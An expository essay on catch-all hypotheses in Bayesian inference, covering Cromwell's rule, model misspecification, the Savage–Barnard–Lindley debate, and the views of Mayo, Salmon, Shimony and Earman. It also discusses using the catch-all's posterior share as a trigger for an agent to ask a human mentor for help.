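# Reserving prior probability for a catch-all hypothesis

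## Why a Bayesian reasoner might leave room for "something else"

In Bayesian statistics and the philosophy of science, the catch-all is the hypothesis that none of the theories under consideration is true. A Bayesian reasoner assigns probabilities to a list of hypotheses and revises them as data come in. In the ordinary version of the method, the probabilities on the list add up to one, which assumes that one of the hypotheses is true. A reasoner who doubts this can reserve some probability for the catch-all.

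The reserve appeals to people who build machines that act on their own, because a machine could stop and ask a person when the probability of "none of these" rises. This would work only if someone can assign the reserve a coherent probability, and if that probability rises when none of the listed hypotheses is true.

### Bayes' theorem with two hypotheses

In *New Theory about Old Evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) describe a food safety inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each one for Salmonella. She has two explicit hypotheses, meaning ones that assign a probability to each possible observation. The first is that the kitchen takes the required precautions, which gives each dish a 1% chance of infection, and the second is that it does not, which raises the chance to 20%. All five tests come back positive.

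The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the data actually observed. For the clean kitchen this is 0.01 multiplied by itself five times, or 10⁻¹⁰. For the unclean kitchen it is 0.2 to the fifth power, or 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. Bayes' theorem turns likelihoods into verdicts on the hypotheses:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

Here P(H) is the prior, the probability of hypothesis H before the evidence E; P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of E if H is true; and P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability of H given E. The denominator P(E) is the marginal likelihood, the average of the likelihoods weighted by the priors. If the inspector gives the two hypotheses equal priors, P(E) is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. The posterior probability that the kitchen is clean is then about 3 in 10 million, and the rest goes to the hypothesis that it is unclean. Dividing by P(E) makes the posteriors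 on the list add up to one, even if every hypothesis on it gave the evidence a low probability.

Both hypotheses fit the results poorly. Even an unclean kitchen would produce five infected dishes out of five only about once in 3,000 visits. The inspector now wonders whether her test strips were contaminated, which would make every test positive whatever was in the food. Under this hypothesis, the data have a probability of one. If its prior had equaled the others', its posterior would be 3,125 times that of the unclean kitchen. But it was not on her list, so its prior in her calculation was zero.

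### Cromwell's rule

A hypothesis with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, because Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood. The statistician Dennis Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, found that the usual Bayesian axioms do not forbid such priors and proposed a further requirement: where a quantity can take only finitely many values, no value should have probability zero. He called it Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to think it possible that it was mistaken. Lindley exempted matters of logic, such as the millionth digit of π, where a probability of zero or one is appropriate once a long enough calculation has settled the answer.

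His main illustration is a reasoner who is certain that a string of zeros and ones comes from independent draws with a one-half chance of each digit. After 100 zeros in a row, this reasoner still gives the next digit an even chance of being a one. These probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability, but the reasoner learns nothing. If the reasoner instead treats the chance as unknown and gives every value some weight, 100 zeros make another zero seem very likely, but a strictly alternating string still leads to a forecast of about one half. A richer model, in which each digit depends on the one before, can predict the alternating string but fails on one that repeats 011. Each model gives no weight to patterns that the next model can express.

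So the rule is easy to follow for possibilities someone has written down. For the others, Lindley advised working with a simplified model as long as its probability is near one, and being ready to abandon it when unexpected data turn up. That is sensible, but it leaves open where the remaining probability goes in the calculation.

### How a closed list produces false certainty

Learning theorists use the term "realizability" for the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses considered. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) states it as the requirement that the true function belong to the class of functions available to the learner. When the assumption fails, the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters yields the distribution the data came from. Models are usually misspecified in practice. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) points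 out that a badly chosen prior matters less as data accumulate, but more data generally do not cure misspecification. The posterior settles on the member of the model class closest to the truth as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is roughly how much log-probability a model loses on average compared with the true one. That member may still be far from the truth, and *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2011) adds that it may not even be the one that predicts best.

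What this does to the probabilities is easiest to see with a coin. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, take a fair coin and a reasoner with two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.4 and that it is 0.6. Both are false, and equally so. With even priors, the posterior odds of the first against the second are

(2/3)^(heads − tails)

and a surplus of twelve heads is enough to push the second hypothesis above 99%. Surpluses of that size are routine. In 1,000 tosses of a fair coin the posterior stays between 1% and 99% only about 27% of the time, and in a million tosses less than 1% of the time. Otherwise the reasoner is nearly certain of one falsehood or the other, and chance decides which. Matters are little better when one hypothesis is nearer the truth. If the choice is between 0.42 and 0.6, the 0.42 hypothesis wins in the long run, but after 1,000 tosses the worse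 hypothesis still has a posterior above 99% in about 15% of cases.

Yang and Zhu, who study evolutionary trees, suspect this effect is a major reason for the implausibly high posteriors in their field, where researchers commonly report the probability of a branching only if it is below 100%. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents the same tendency in macroeconomics and neuroscience, where nearly all the probability goes to one model even when other measures of fit show little difference between the candidates.

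The arithmetic is correct. If the chance of heads really were either 0.4 or 0.6, a surplus of twelve heads would be excellent evidence for 0.6. But the posterior is conditional on one of those two values being right, and ignoring that condition leads to error.

### The catch-all's share

The catch-all lets a Bayesian reasoner assign probability to the possibility that every explicit hypothesis is false. Wenmackers and Romeijn define it as the negation of all the explicit hypotheses taken together. It has no other content, so it makes no predictions of its own.

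Let τ be the catch-all's prior share, the probability it has before the data. The explicit hypotheses divide the remaining 1 − τ in the same proportions as before. Let m be the marginal likelihood of the explicit list, worked out as if the list were complete, and let x be the likelihood of the catch-all. The data can come about in two ways, with the truth off the list or on it, so their total probability is

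P(E) = τx + (1 − τ)m

Bayes' theorem then gives the catch-all's probability after the data:

posterior share = τx / (τx + (1 − τ)m)

The data multiply the prior odds τ/(1 − τ) by x/m, a ratio of marginal likelihoods called a Bayes factor. Including the catch-all changes the total probability of the explicit hypotheses but not their probabilities relative to one another, so the inspector's hypothesis that the kitchen is unclean remains about three million times as probable as her hypothesis that it is clean.

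Suppose a reasoner reserves 1% for the catch-all, and the observed data have a probability of one in a million if one of the listed hypotheses is true. The catch-all's posterior probability then depends on x, the probability of the data if the catch-all is true. If x is also one in a million, the posterior stays at 1%. If x is one in a thousand, it rises to 10⁻⁵ / (10⁻⁵ + 0.99 × 10⁻⁶), or about 91%. If x is one in a billion, it falls to about 0.001%.

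The formula also shows when a reasoner can safely ignore the reserve. No likelihood exceeds one, so if the data have a probability of one half under the listed hypotheses, a 1% reserve cannot grow beyond about 2%. Fitelson and Thomason (2008) reach the same conclusion more generally in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*. A reasoner may leave out improbable or unknown theories if some known theory makes the data reasonably probable, or if it is certain that no unknown theory makes the data very probable. They suspect that neither condition has often held in the history of science.

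Fitelson and Thomason give an example of how far the calculation can go wrong when a reasoner leaves out a theory with a tiny prior. An urn holds 10¹⁵ balls. Theory A, with a prior of about one half, says that all of them carry the letter A except for a single Z. Theories B, C and so on make the same claim for their own letters, with progressively smaller priors. The last theory, with a prior of about 1.5 in 100 million, says that every ball is a Z. Someone draws a Z. A reasoner who has dropped the last theory as negligible still gives Theory A a probability of about one half, because the remaining theories all gave the draw the same probability. With the last theory restored, Theory A falls to about 3 in 100 million. (Fitelson and Thomason print 3 × 10⁻⁷, but their inputs give a tenth of that.) Gelman and Shalizi cite this result against the idea that adding "none of the above" to a model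 is a minor technical fix. They argue that even if one could calculate its likelihood, the effect on the posterior would in general be substantial.

The share therefore depends on τ and x. The first is a judgement of how likely it is that the list leaves out the truth. The second is harder to make sense of, since it is the probability of particular data if some unspecified theory is true, and the statisticians Leonard Savage and George Barnard disagreed over whether such a probability exists. Wenmackers and Romeijn don't assign a value to either. Anyone who wants a figure for the share has to supply both, and for x that means a stand-in likelihood assigned by convention or estimate.

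### The share as a trigger

For an agent that acts on its posterior, such as a robot or a program that manages a power plant, the list of hypotheses is the set of world models it can represent. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) extends the statistical definition of misspecification to AI systems, calling a system misspecified when the true process lies outside that set. Such an agent could use a trigger, a rule for handing the decision to a mentor (a person or trusted policy) whenever the catch-all's posterior probability passes a threshold. With a reserve of 1% and a threshold of 50%, the agent asks for help once the data are more than 99 times as probable under the catch-all as under the list.

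A trigger for asking a mentor for help can fail in two ways. It can raise a false alarm, where the agent asks for help even though one of its explicit hypotheses is true. This wastes the mentor's time, and a mentor who gets too many false alarms may stop answering. It can also miss an error, where none of the explicit hypotheses is true but the agent carries on without asking, perhaps with 99% confidence in one of them.

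Suppose an agent's only explicit hypothesis is that a coin is fair, and the coin is fair. Any exact sequence of 20 tosses then has a probability of just under one in a million. If the agent sets x, the stand-in likelihood, at one in a thousand for every sequence, it will put the catch-all at 91% and call for help whatever the tosses show. This value of x is too high, because there are about a million possible sequences and their probabilities would add up to about a thousand instead of one. A low m is not by itself evidence against the listed hypotheses, because every sufficiently detailed observation is improbable. Lindley likewise held that what matters is whether a reasonable alternative would explain the observation.

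A coherent stand-in removes that fault but can still be slow. Suppose Yang and Zhu's reasoner, who considers only 0.4 and 0.6 as the probability of heads for a fair coin, adds a 1% catch-all that treats every possible number of heads as equally probable. If the tosses divide evenly between heads and tails, the catch-all's probability falls to about 0.5% after 10 tosses, returns to roughly 1% after 100, and exceeds 99.99% after 1,000. An agent that had to act within the first 100 tosses would have had no warning that both of the values it considered were wrong.

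Designers have more control over false alarms than over missed errors. The explicit hypotheses specify what data to expect if one of them is true, so a designer can calculate in advance how often the trigger will give a false alarm. To calculate how often it will miss a real error, the designer would need to know what the data look like when the truth is something else. The misspecification detector in *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) has no catch-all and measures the mismatch between model and data directly, but it requires the same choice of threshold. Its designers set the threshold so that the mismatch exceeds it in only a tolerable fraction of held-out validation cases. In their tests, the detector still missed contamination that was too small to trigger it.

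## Savage, Barnard and Lindley on the "something else" hypothesis

Savage had said that probabilities differ from likelihoods in that the probabilities of a complete list of hypotheses add up to one, while their likelihoods can add up to anything. Barnard objected in *The “catch-all” factor*, an extract from a discussion published in 1962, that probabilities add up to one only if the list covers every possibility. Nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain a set of data, so the list ought to allow for "something that we had not thought of yet". Then there is no known total to divide by, and probability loses its advantage over likelihood. Barnard preferred to discuss evidence in terms of likelihoods, which need no complete list.

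Savage replied that anyone can complete the list by adding "something else" at the bottom. In principle, a person has a probability for "something else" and probabilities for the data if it is true, as for any other hypothesis. He admitted that in practice its likelihood is apt to be "particularly vague", which he called an unpleasant reality. Its prior might be poorly defined too, but he thought it was usually very small. He said the completed list would be quite workable for anyone who could believe in good faith that "something else" was rather improbable.

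Barnard then asked for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else". His own answer was that we do not know, because only a well-defined hypothesis yields probabilities for data. The rules of probability permit very different answers. One could say one half, by symmetry, but then "something else" gives any sequence of ten tosses a probability of 1/1,024, as the hypothesis of a fair coin does, and no result can shift probability between the two. Barnard raised the opposite extreme in 1972, in a passage that the philosopher Deborah Mayo quotes in *Severe Testing*. Any hypothesis, he said, has a rival on which things had to turn out as they did. If the whole catch-all consisted of that rival, its likelihood would be one, and ten tosses would raise a 1% reserve to 91%.

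### Conditional posteriors

Savage's second defense left the catch-all out of the calculation. He took the question of the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. Even for a given isotope and pressure, the question hides some alternatives. Californium might turn straight into gas without melting, or soften gradually as glass does. Bayes' theorem will still produce a posterior for the melting point on the condition that there is one:

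P(H | E, list) = P(H | list) × P(E | H) / m

Here m is the marginal likelihood of the explicit list, as before. The formula includes neither the prior probability that californium has no melting point nor the likelihood of the thermometer reading in that case. Savage added that an experimenter might find evidence that the idea of a melting point does not apply. But the formula has no term for that evidence.

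Lindley took the same position and called Barnard's objection a red herring. A posterior, he said, describes how probability divides among the hypotheses that people have suggested, and if somebody produces a brilliant new one tomorrow, "of course we bring it in". The statistician M. S. Bartlett protested that this was inconsistent, since the new hypothesis would have a prior of zero one day and a positive prior the next. Lindley answered that its prior had always been some positive amount ε, and that his posterior was conditional on the other 1 − ε. Barnard pointed out that ε could be anything up to one, and that the "choice of letter has an emotional significance", since mathematicians normally use ε for something tiny. Lindley did not mind how large ε was, as long as it was not one.

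Barnard's next objection was that conditional posteriors from different experiments are not comparable. Suppose a statistician considers one set of alternatives and concludes that a penny has a one-third probability of being unbiased, then gets the same answer for a second penny using a different set of alternatives. Lindley held that a third means the same thing in both cases and that he would bet at 2 to 1 on either. Barnard replied that this would be right only if he knew that the conditions were true. If the catch-all's posterior probability is 1% for the first penny and 90% for the second, the unconditional probabilities that the pennies are unbiased are 33% and 3.3%. I. J. Good suggested a conditional bet, which is void if the truth is not on the list. Barnard agreed that one could make such a bet but said it was not what statisticians wanted. E. S. Pearson remarked that statisticians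 start out knowing perfectly well that their probabilities are conditional and forget it when they reach the answer.

Lindley's position is coherent and describes most Bayesian practice, but accepting it means conceding Barnard's main point. Likelihoods serve as well as conditional probabilities for comparing two listed hypotheses. Barnard said at the end that probability was supposed to add the odds on a hypothesis against the rest of the universe, and a conditional posterior does not supply those odds. An agent also cannot use a conditional posterior to decide when to ask for help, because it leaves out the catch-all's share of the probability. Such an agent usually cannot make conditional bets either, because it cannot take back an action when it learns that its list was incomplete.

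### Whether a small prior is enough

Savage's first defense keeps the catch-all in the calculation and relies on its being improbable. The example of the food inspector with five positive tests shows how improbable it would have to be. Her two listed hypotheses give the data a marginal likelihood of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. Suppose her catch-all contains only the hypothesis of contaminated test strips, which makes the data certain. A prior probability of 1% for the catch-all then rises to 98%, 0.1% rises to 86%, and one in 10,000 rises to 38%. To keep the posterior under 1%, the prior would have to be below about 1.6 in a million. Many people would call one in 10,000 "rather improbable", but she would be badly wrong if she ignored a catch-all with that prior.

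Fitelson and Thomason refute a general version of Savage's condition. This version assumes that if the priors of all the known theories add up to nearly one, those priors and the theories' likelihoods can be used to approximate the posterior of any theory very accurately, without considering unknown theories. They find this assumption, more or less explicitly, in several Bayesian accounts of the history of science.

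The assumption is appealing partly because a similar result is true. Suppose we drop the least probable rivals to a theory T, and their combined prior is less than a small fraction δ of the total probability that T is false. The likelihood of "T is false" then changes by less than δ, because no dropped rival can have a likelihood above one. But Bayes' theorem uses ratios of likelihoods, and the ratio of two likelihoods can be enormous even when the difference between them is small. In their urn example, the probability of drawing a Z if Theory A is false is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ with the all-Z theory on the list and 10⁻¹⁵ without it. These probabilities differ by only about 3 in 100 million, but the first is about 30 million times the second.

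Fitelson and Thomason's second example is about the shape of the Earth. They give the theory that the Earth is roughly a sphere resting on nothing a prior of 0.999999, and divide the remaining millionth among disks, doughnuts, turtles, elephants and a residual "none of the above". They then suppose that every photograph and measurement from space had shown a body with four corners joined by straight edges. Nobody had proposed a tetrahedral Earth, so the approximate calculation leaves it out. The full calculation includes it, with a prior of 10⁻⁷ and a likelihood of almost one. The sphere's posterior probability is 0.99999 in the approximate calculation and about 0.001 in the full one. They don't state the likelihood of such photographs on a round Earth, but their answer implies about one in ten billion.

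So a theory can begin with near certainty and still be unsafe. The first of their two conditions for ignoring unknown theories is that some known theory makes the data reasonably probable, but that theory must also have a prior well above that of the theories left out. Suppose a known theory and the catch-all each have a prior of one in a million and each make the data certain, while everything else makes the data almost impossible. Each then has a posterior probability of about one half, but a reasoner who ignored the catch-all would be nearly sure of the known theory.

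The second condition raises Barnard's question about the penny again. To be sure that no unknown theory makes the data very probable, an agent has to know something about the catch-all's likelihood, which Savage called vague. Savage's condition restricts only the prior. That is enough when the listed hypotheses fit the data well, but an agent most needs the catch-all when they fit badly.

### Mayo's objection and the retreat to ratios

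Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, calls the probability of the evidence given that a theory is false the "Bayesian catchall factor", and shows how much a conclusion can depend on it. Her example is the philosopher Jon Dorling's reconstruction of a puzzle about the moon. Newtonian theory, together with the assumption that tidal friction was negligible, gave the wrong figure for the moon's acceleration. Astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption. Dorling gives the theory a prior of 0.9 and the assumption a prior of 0.6. If friction does matter, the observed acceleration has a probability of, say, 0.05, whether or not Newton was right. If friction is negligible and Newton was wrong, it has a probability of 0.001. The posterior of Newtonian theory is then 0.897, almost the same as its prior, while the posterior of the assumption that friction is negligible falls to 0.003.

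The catch-all enters the calculation through the 0.001, which expresses the opinion that no rival to Newton would have led anyone to expect the anomaly. If an unknown rival instead made the anomaly certain even with negligible friction, that figure would become 1, the probability of Newtonian theory would fall to 0.225, and the probability that friction is negligible would rise to 0.75. Subjective Bayesians reply that the 0.001 accurately records what scientists believed at the time. Mayo objects that this only redescribes the scientists' conclusion, since anyone with different opinions could use the same theorem to blame Newton. Dorling also gave all rivals to Newton a combined prior probability of just 10%, whereas the philosopher Abner Shimony advised reserving a fairly large share for the catch-all, though he declined to give a number.

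Wesley Salmon, a philosopher sympathetic to Bayesian methods, thought the catch-all's likelihood "utterly intractable", because to know it "we would have to predict the future course of the history of science". He proposed comparing two theories by the ratio of their posteriors:

P(T₁ | E) / P(T₂ | E) = [P(T₁) × P(E | T₁)] / [P(T₂) × P(E | T₂)]

The total probability of the evidence cancels out, which removes the catch-all from the calculation. John Earman, another philosopher of science, asked how anyone could then make decisions in the usual Bayesian way, which requires probabilities and not just their ratios. Mayo adds that if the priors in the formula come from earlier applications of Bayes' theorem, those applications needed the catch-all's likelihood.

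Ratios are also a poor guide to whether either theory is any good. In a 2025 article, Mayo discusses an example that compares the hypothesis that all swans are black with the hypothesis that 90% are white. A single white swan refutes the first, so the Bayes factor in favor of the second is infinite, although one bird is hardly a test of it. Suppose three of the next ten swans are white. The Bayes factor is still infinite, but an unlisted hypothesis that 30% are white makes that sequence about 30,000 times as probable as the 90% hypothesis does.

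Mayo's alternative, error statistics, does not assign probabilities to hypotheses. It measures how severely the data have tested a claim. A claim passes a severe test if it agrees with the data and the test had a high probability of producing worse agreement if the claim were false. Suppose 100 readings of water temperature, with a known standard deviation of 10 degrees, average 152. If the true mean were 150 or less, about 98% or more of such samples would have a lower average, so the claim that the mean exceeds 150 has passed a severe test. The claim that the mean exceeds 153 has a severity of only 0.16, which is too low to pass.

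This avoids a prior for unknown theories, but only by defining "false" within a statistical model. In the example, the claim is false only if the mean is some other number. Mayo acknowledges that the hypotheses are exhaustive only relative to the model and that the model's assumptions need separate checks. If someone had expected a mean of 100 and the readings averaged 152, which is 52 standard errors higher, Mayo would suspect the thermometer. That seems right, but the suspicion comes from outside the severity calculation, much as the inspector's worry about her test strips came from outside her two hypotheses.

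Noah van Dongen, Jan Sprenger and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers answered in 2023 with a Bayesian version of severity. They require a large Bayes factor for a claim and a low probability of misleading evidence for it if its competitor is true. Mayo objects that the second condition should read "if the claim is false", which covers far more than one competitor. When two exact hypotheses are fixed in advance and one of them is true, the Bayesian version does guarantee that the chance of the data favoring the false one by more than a factor of c is at most 1/c. The same reasoning limits false alarms from a catch-all trigger. With one exact explicit hypothesis, a coherent stand-in likelihood chosen in advance and a threshold of 99 to 1, an agent whose hypothesis is true will call for help by mistake at most about 1% of the time at any one check. The bound does not limit how often the agent misses an error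 when the truth is neither the explicit hypothesis nor the stand-in.

### Checking the model from outside

Gelman and Shalizi draw a different lesson from Fitelson and Thomason. Having rejected "none of the above" as a minor fix, they give up trying to make the list complete. They compare the situation to the principal-agent problem in economics, in which an employer cannot fully monitor an employee. The agent is an idealized Bayesian, now often approximated in software, who is certain that one of the listed hypotheses is exactly true, while the principal is the statistician, who lacks that certainty. Convergence theorems do not help, because they assume that the truth is on the list. When it is not, the idealized Bayesian still gives zero probability to the data that would lead it astray.

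The statistician therefore has to check the model from outside. In a posterior predictive check, the statistician draws parameter values from the posterior, simulates a data set the size of the real one from each, and sees whether the real data look like the simulated data. To quantify the comparison, the statistician picks a test statistic, a feature of the data that would be large if the model fitted badly. The p-value is the proportion of simulated data sets in which that feature is at least as large as in the real data.

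Such a check can help in the example of the fair coin whose chance of heads a reasoner takes to be 0.4 or 0.6. Suppose the statistic measures how close the tosses come to an even split. If they split exactly evenly, the p-value is about 20% after 10 tosses, 1% after 100 and 3 in 100 billion after 1,000. The 1% catch-all described earlier had still not grown after 100 tosses, so the check can give an earlier warning, but only because someone chose a statistic that suits this particular error. A statistic that counted long runs of heads would have been much less useful.

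In their work on American elections, Gelman and Shalizi began with a model in which income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs of the survey averages against the fitted curves showed that the model did not fit. When they let the effect vary by state, they found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never computed the probability that any of these models was true. This kind of check also doesn't require a rival model. Physicists around 1900 could tell from the orbit of Mercury and other anomalies that Newtonian physics had problems before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

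Bayesians disagreed about how much of their framework this required them to give up. Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013), in *The humble Bayesian*, agree that models need checking, but want to keep Bayesian inference at the center. They suggest expressing belief as odds between models, which leaves open whether the probabilities of the listed models add up to one. Odds of a million to one for model A over model B would then not mean that A is 99.9999% likely to be true. Like Salmon's proposal, which it closely resembles, this stops the reasoner from claiming too much but doesn't give a probability for the unlisted models.

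Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, objects to the p-value because it depends on which statistic the analyst picks. He generated 50 data points from a curve with occasional outliers and fitted a straight line. The bend was visible on a graph, but a statistic designed to detect it, which compared the two end points with the two in the middle, gave a p-value of 11.6%, too high to reject the line. When Kruschke added a curvature term to the model, its estimated coefficient was 0.23, with 95% of the posterior between 0.20 and 0.26. He concludes that an analyst who sees a discrepancy should expand the model to include it and then estimate the expanded model. This is good advice once someone has noticed the discrepancy and thought of a term to describe it, but by then the new hypothesis has been specified and is no longer part of the catch-all.

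Borsboom and Haig (2013), in *How to practise Bayesian statistics outside the Bayesian church*, complain that Gelman and Shalizi don't explain how researchers come up with new models. In a rejoinder printed alongside that paper, Gelman and Shalizi agree that their philosophy is incomplete, and imagine programming an artificial intelligence to do the whole job. The program could easily do the inference, and might even expand its models by recombining existing pieces. In 2013, however, they could not see how it would check its models without a "homunculus" to judge whether the real data looked different from the simulated data. A designer can choose the test statistics beforehand and let the program compute the p-values, but Kruschke's straight line passed this kind of check.

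## Shimony's catch-all without a number

Abner Shimony, like Savage, kept the catch-all among the hypotheses, but he would not assign it a numerical probability. His essay *Scientific Inference* (1970) defends what he called tempered personalism. Plain personalism, Savage's position, treats probabilities as one person's degrees of belief and requires only that they be coherent. In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, Salmon gives the example of a scientist who assigns a hypothesis a tiny prior because of a hangover or a dislike of its author's politics. Such a scientist breaks no rule of probability. Shimony added a rule about priors to exclude assignments of this kind.

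### Seriously proposed hypotheses

Under the tempering condition, investigators must give every seriously proposed hypothesis a prior high enough that the evidence could lead them to accept it by the end of the investigation. In *Vindication*, Shimony credits the principle to Harold Jeffreys, who stated it in 1939.

How high the prior must be depends on the results the investigation could produce. Suppose the food inspector plans to test five dishes and somebody has seriously proposed that her test strips are contaminated. The best result for that hypothesis is five positives, which are 3,125 times as probable if the strips are contaminated as if the kitchen is unclean. If she gives contaminated strips a prior less than 1/3,125 of the prior for an unclean kitchen, no result can make them the more probable explanation, and she has in effect rejected the hypothesis before testing.

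Nobody can do this calculation for the catch-all, because it has no likelihood. Wenmackers and Romeijn, who report Shimony's advice to give it no numerical weight, add the related reason that people usually arrive at a theory's prior by comparing it with other theories, which they can't do for the catch-all because it doesn't specify a theory.

In Salmon's account, Shimony still thought the catch-all should have a fairly high prior, based on what experience teaches about science. Hypotheses that serious scientists advance sometimes succeed, so their priors should not be negligible. But science is difficult, and often nobody has yet conceived of the theory that will succeed, so the listed hypotheses should have fairly low priors.

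Calling the catch-all's probability fairly high while refusing to give it a value is awkward, because a scientist who assigns 0.2 to one theory and 0.3 to another has assigned 0.5 to the catch-all by subtraction. The two pieces of advice are consistent only if the numbers for the listed theories are relative weights, so that 0.2 and 0.3 mean just that the second theory is 1.5 times as probable as the first.

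The idea that rational inference should depend on which hypotheses people have proposed has a precedent in Hilary Putnam's *Degree of Confirmation and Inductive Logic* (1963). Putnam was attacking Rudolf Carnap's attempt to fix all inductive probabilities in advance by logical rules. In its simplest form, the argument is that for any computable method of forecasting the next digit in a string of zeros and ones, one can build a string by always choosing the digit to which the method gives the lower probability, or a zero if the probabilities are equal. The string follows a definite rule, since anyone can compute it by running the method. Yet the method never gives the string's next digit a probability above one half, so after n digits it has given the string a probability of at most 1/2ⁿ. If the string's rule had a positive prior, the string's probability could never fall below that prior.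 So the prior must be zero, and the method violates Cromwell's rule.

Putnam's alternative was for an investigator to wait until someone proposes a hypothesis that fits the data, accept it, and keep it until the data refute it. If somebody eventually proposes the rule behind the string, the investigator will come to accept it. On this view the list of hypotheses is always unfinished, and a computable forecaster's catch-all will always contain something.

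The philosopher Paul Teller accepted the tempering condition but objected that Shimony had not fully explained what counts as "seriously proposed". He also objected that, whatever the phrase means, Shimony could not settle by argument alone, as he had tried to, whether seriously proposed hypotheses are more likely than all the others to come close to the truth, because that is a factual question.

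Shimony replied that a precise definition of a serious proposal would be arbitrary, while having no definition would leave too much to individual judgement. He offered a rough criterion: a serious proposal is one made in circumstances that have produced good hypotheses in the past. He preferred to read this broadly, so that a proposal could qualify by meeting the standards of scientific institutions even if its author had no credentials from them. On the second objection, he conceded that he had probably been wrong to separate the two kinds of argument so sharply, and that the history of science must help to decide which proposals are serious. But he thought that history alone could not settle this, because extrapolating from past successes to unknown truths is itself an inductive leap. He argued for making the leap because people who want systematic knowledge have nothing to lose by it.

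Teller was asking, in effect, how much probability to assign to the listed hypotheses and how much to reserve for unlisted ones, and Shimony gave no amount. His discussion of experimental error shows how he expected investigators to manage without one. Suppose one of two investigators suspects a bias in the sampling. They can run a separate check, after which their likelihoods will usually agree closely. There may still be a bias that neither has thought of, but Shimony held that if such unspecified suspicions could undermine every test, skepticism would "block the road to inquiry".

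This is sensible advice for a scientist who can keep checking and has colleagues who will raise suspicions. For the inspector, it means testing the strips if she suspects them and otherwise trusting her results. But the agent that most needs a warning is one that has never considered contaminated strips, and it has nothing specific to check.

### Two rivals that both fit badly

Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, agreed that a complete list needs Shimony's catch-all but denied that it could compete with the theories on the list, since it is not a genuine scientific theory. His main difficulty was with its likelihood. He thought priors could be rough estimates of how often hypotheses of a certain kind succeed, but there is no such guide for the likelihood. The catch-all includes hypotheses that make the evidence certain, but Salmon points out that we can infer nothing from this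 about the probability of the evidence under the catch-all as a whole. That depends on how the catch-all's prior probability is divided among hypotheses nobody has thought of.

Shimony therefore retreats to the ratio of two theories' posteriors, in which the catch-all cancels. Under the resulting rule, a scientist who initially considers one theory ten times as probable as its rival should switch once the evidence is more than ten times as probable under the rival as under the first theory.

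Salmon's rule can miss evidence for the catch-all, as his own historical cases show. In 1831 the physicist David Brewster reviewed the two leading theories of light, the wave theory and the particle theory. He had discovered that sunlight passing through certain gases loses some very narrow bands of color and keeps the colors on either side. Neither theory could explain these dark lines. Suppose each gave them a probability of one in a million. The ratio of the likelihoods is then one, exactly as if both theories had predicted the lines with certainty. Salmon remarks that "with hindsight" the catch-all was looking very strong, since the explanation had to wait for twentieth-century physics, but nobody could have learned this from his formula in 1831.

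Poor fit can also mislead in the other direction. Galileo saw Venus pass through a broad range of phases, which the Copernican system predicts and the Ptolemaic system rules out. But if the Earth moves, the stars should appear to shift position over the year, and astronomers could detect no shift. The stars might have been too far away for it to be visible, but at the time that seemed a desperate excuse. Someone comparing only these two systems had to prefer the Copernican one by an infinite ratio, even though it fitted the missing shift badly. Tycho Brahe's system, in which the Sun circles the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun, gave both observations a probability of one, and Salmon considers it clearly the best theory available until Newton. But the stars really are that far away, so a contemporary who took the poor fit as a sign that the truth was off the list would have been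 wrong about whether the Earth moves, although the same inference would have been right about light.

### Shaving off new theories

Comparing listed theories also leaves open what to do when someone adds a new one. In *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), John Earman proposed taking the new theory's prior out of the catch-all, which he called shaving off. In a passage that Wenmackers and Romeijn quote, he describes the catch-all as "a well for initial probabilities for as yet unborn theories". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* use the example of a newly discovered disease, which moves from the catch-all to become an explicit hypothesis about the cause of a patient's symptoms. If its prior comes entirely from the catch-all, the priors of the known diseases do not change.

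Earman was not satisfied with this scheme, and one of his worries was that the well runs dry. Suppose two theories have priors of 0.25 each and the catch-all has the remaining 0.5. Each new theory takes half of what is left in the catch-all, so the prior of the kth newcomer is

0.5 × (1/2)ᵏ

The first new theory gets a prior of 0.25, the second 0.125 and the tenth about 0.0005. To become as probable as one of the original theories, the tenth needs evidence that is 512 times as probable under it as under that theory. The twentieth needs a factor of about 524,000. Giving each new theory a smaller fraction of the remaining catch-all would slow the decline but not prevent it, because the new theories' priors can never add up to more than 0.5. At most 50 of them could have a prior of 1%.

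This conflicts with the tempering condition. If the inspector's five tests can shift the odds by a factor of at most 3,125, the twelfth newcomer can still overtake an original theory, but the thirteenth, which needs a factor of 4,096, cannot. Its handicap comes only from the order in which people thought of the theories. More tests would eventually make up the difference, so the handicap matters most when evidence is scarce or a decision cannot wait.

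Earman also worried that shaving off does not describe scientific revolutions, in which a radically new theory changes the space of possibilities. Shaving off assumes that the old catch-all already contained the new theory. That is plausible for a new disease, but less so for a theory that changes what scientists think they are observing.

Wenmackers and Romeijn partly answer this worry by defining the catch-all very broadly. They fix the set of possible observations and count every way of assigning probabilities to those observations as a possible hypothesis. The catch-all contains all the hypotheses that no existing theory has produced. For the inspector, it includes every infection rate other than 1% and 20%, and hypotheses on which one dish's result affects the next. Any new theory, however strange, can come out of this catch-all, provided that it concerns the same observations.

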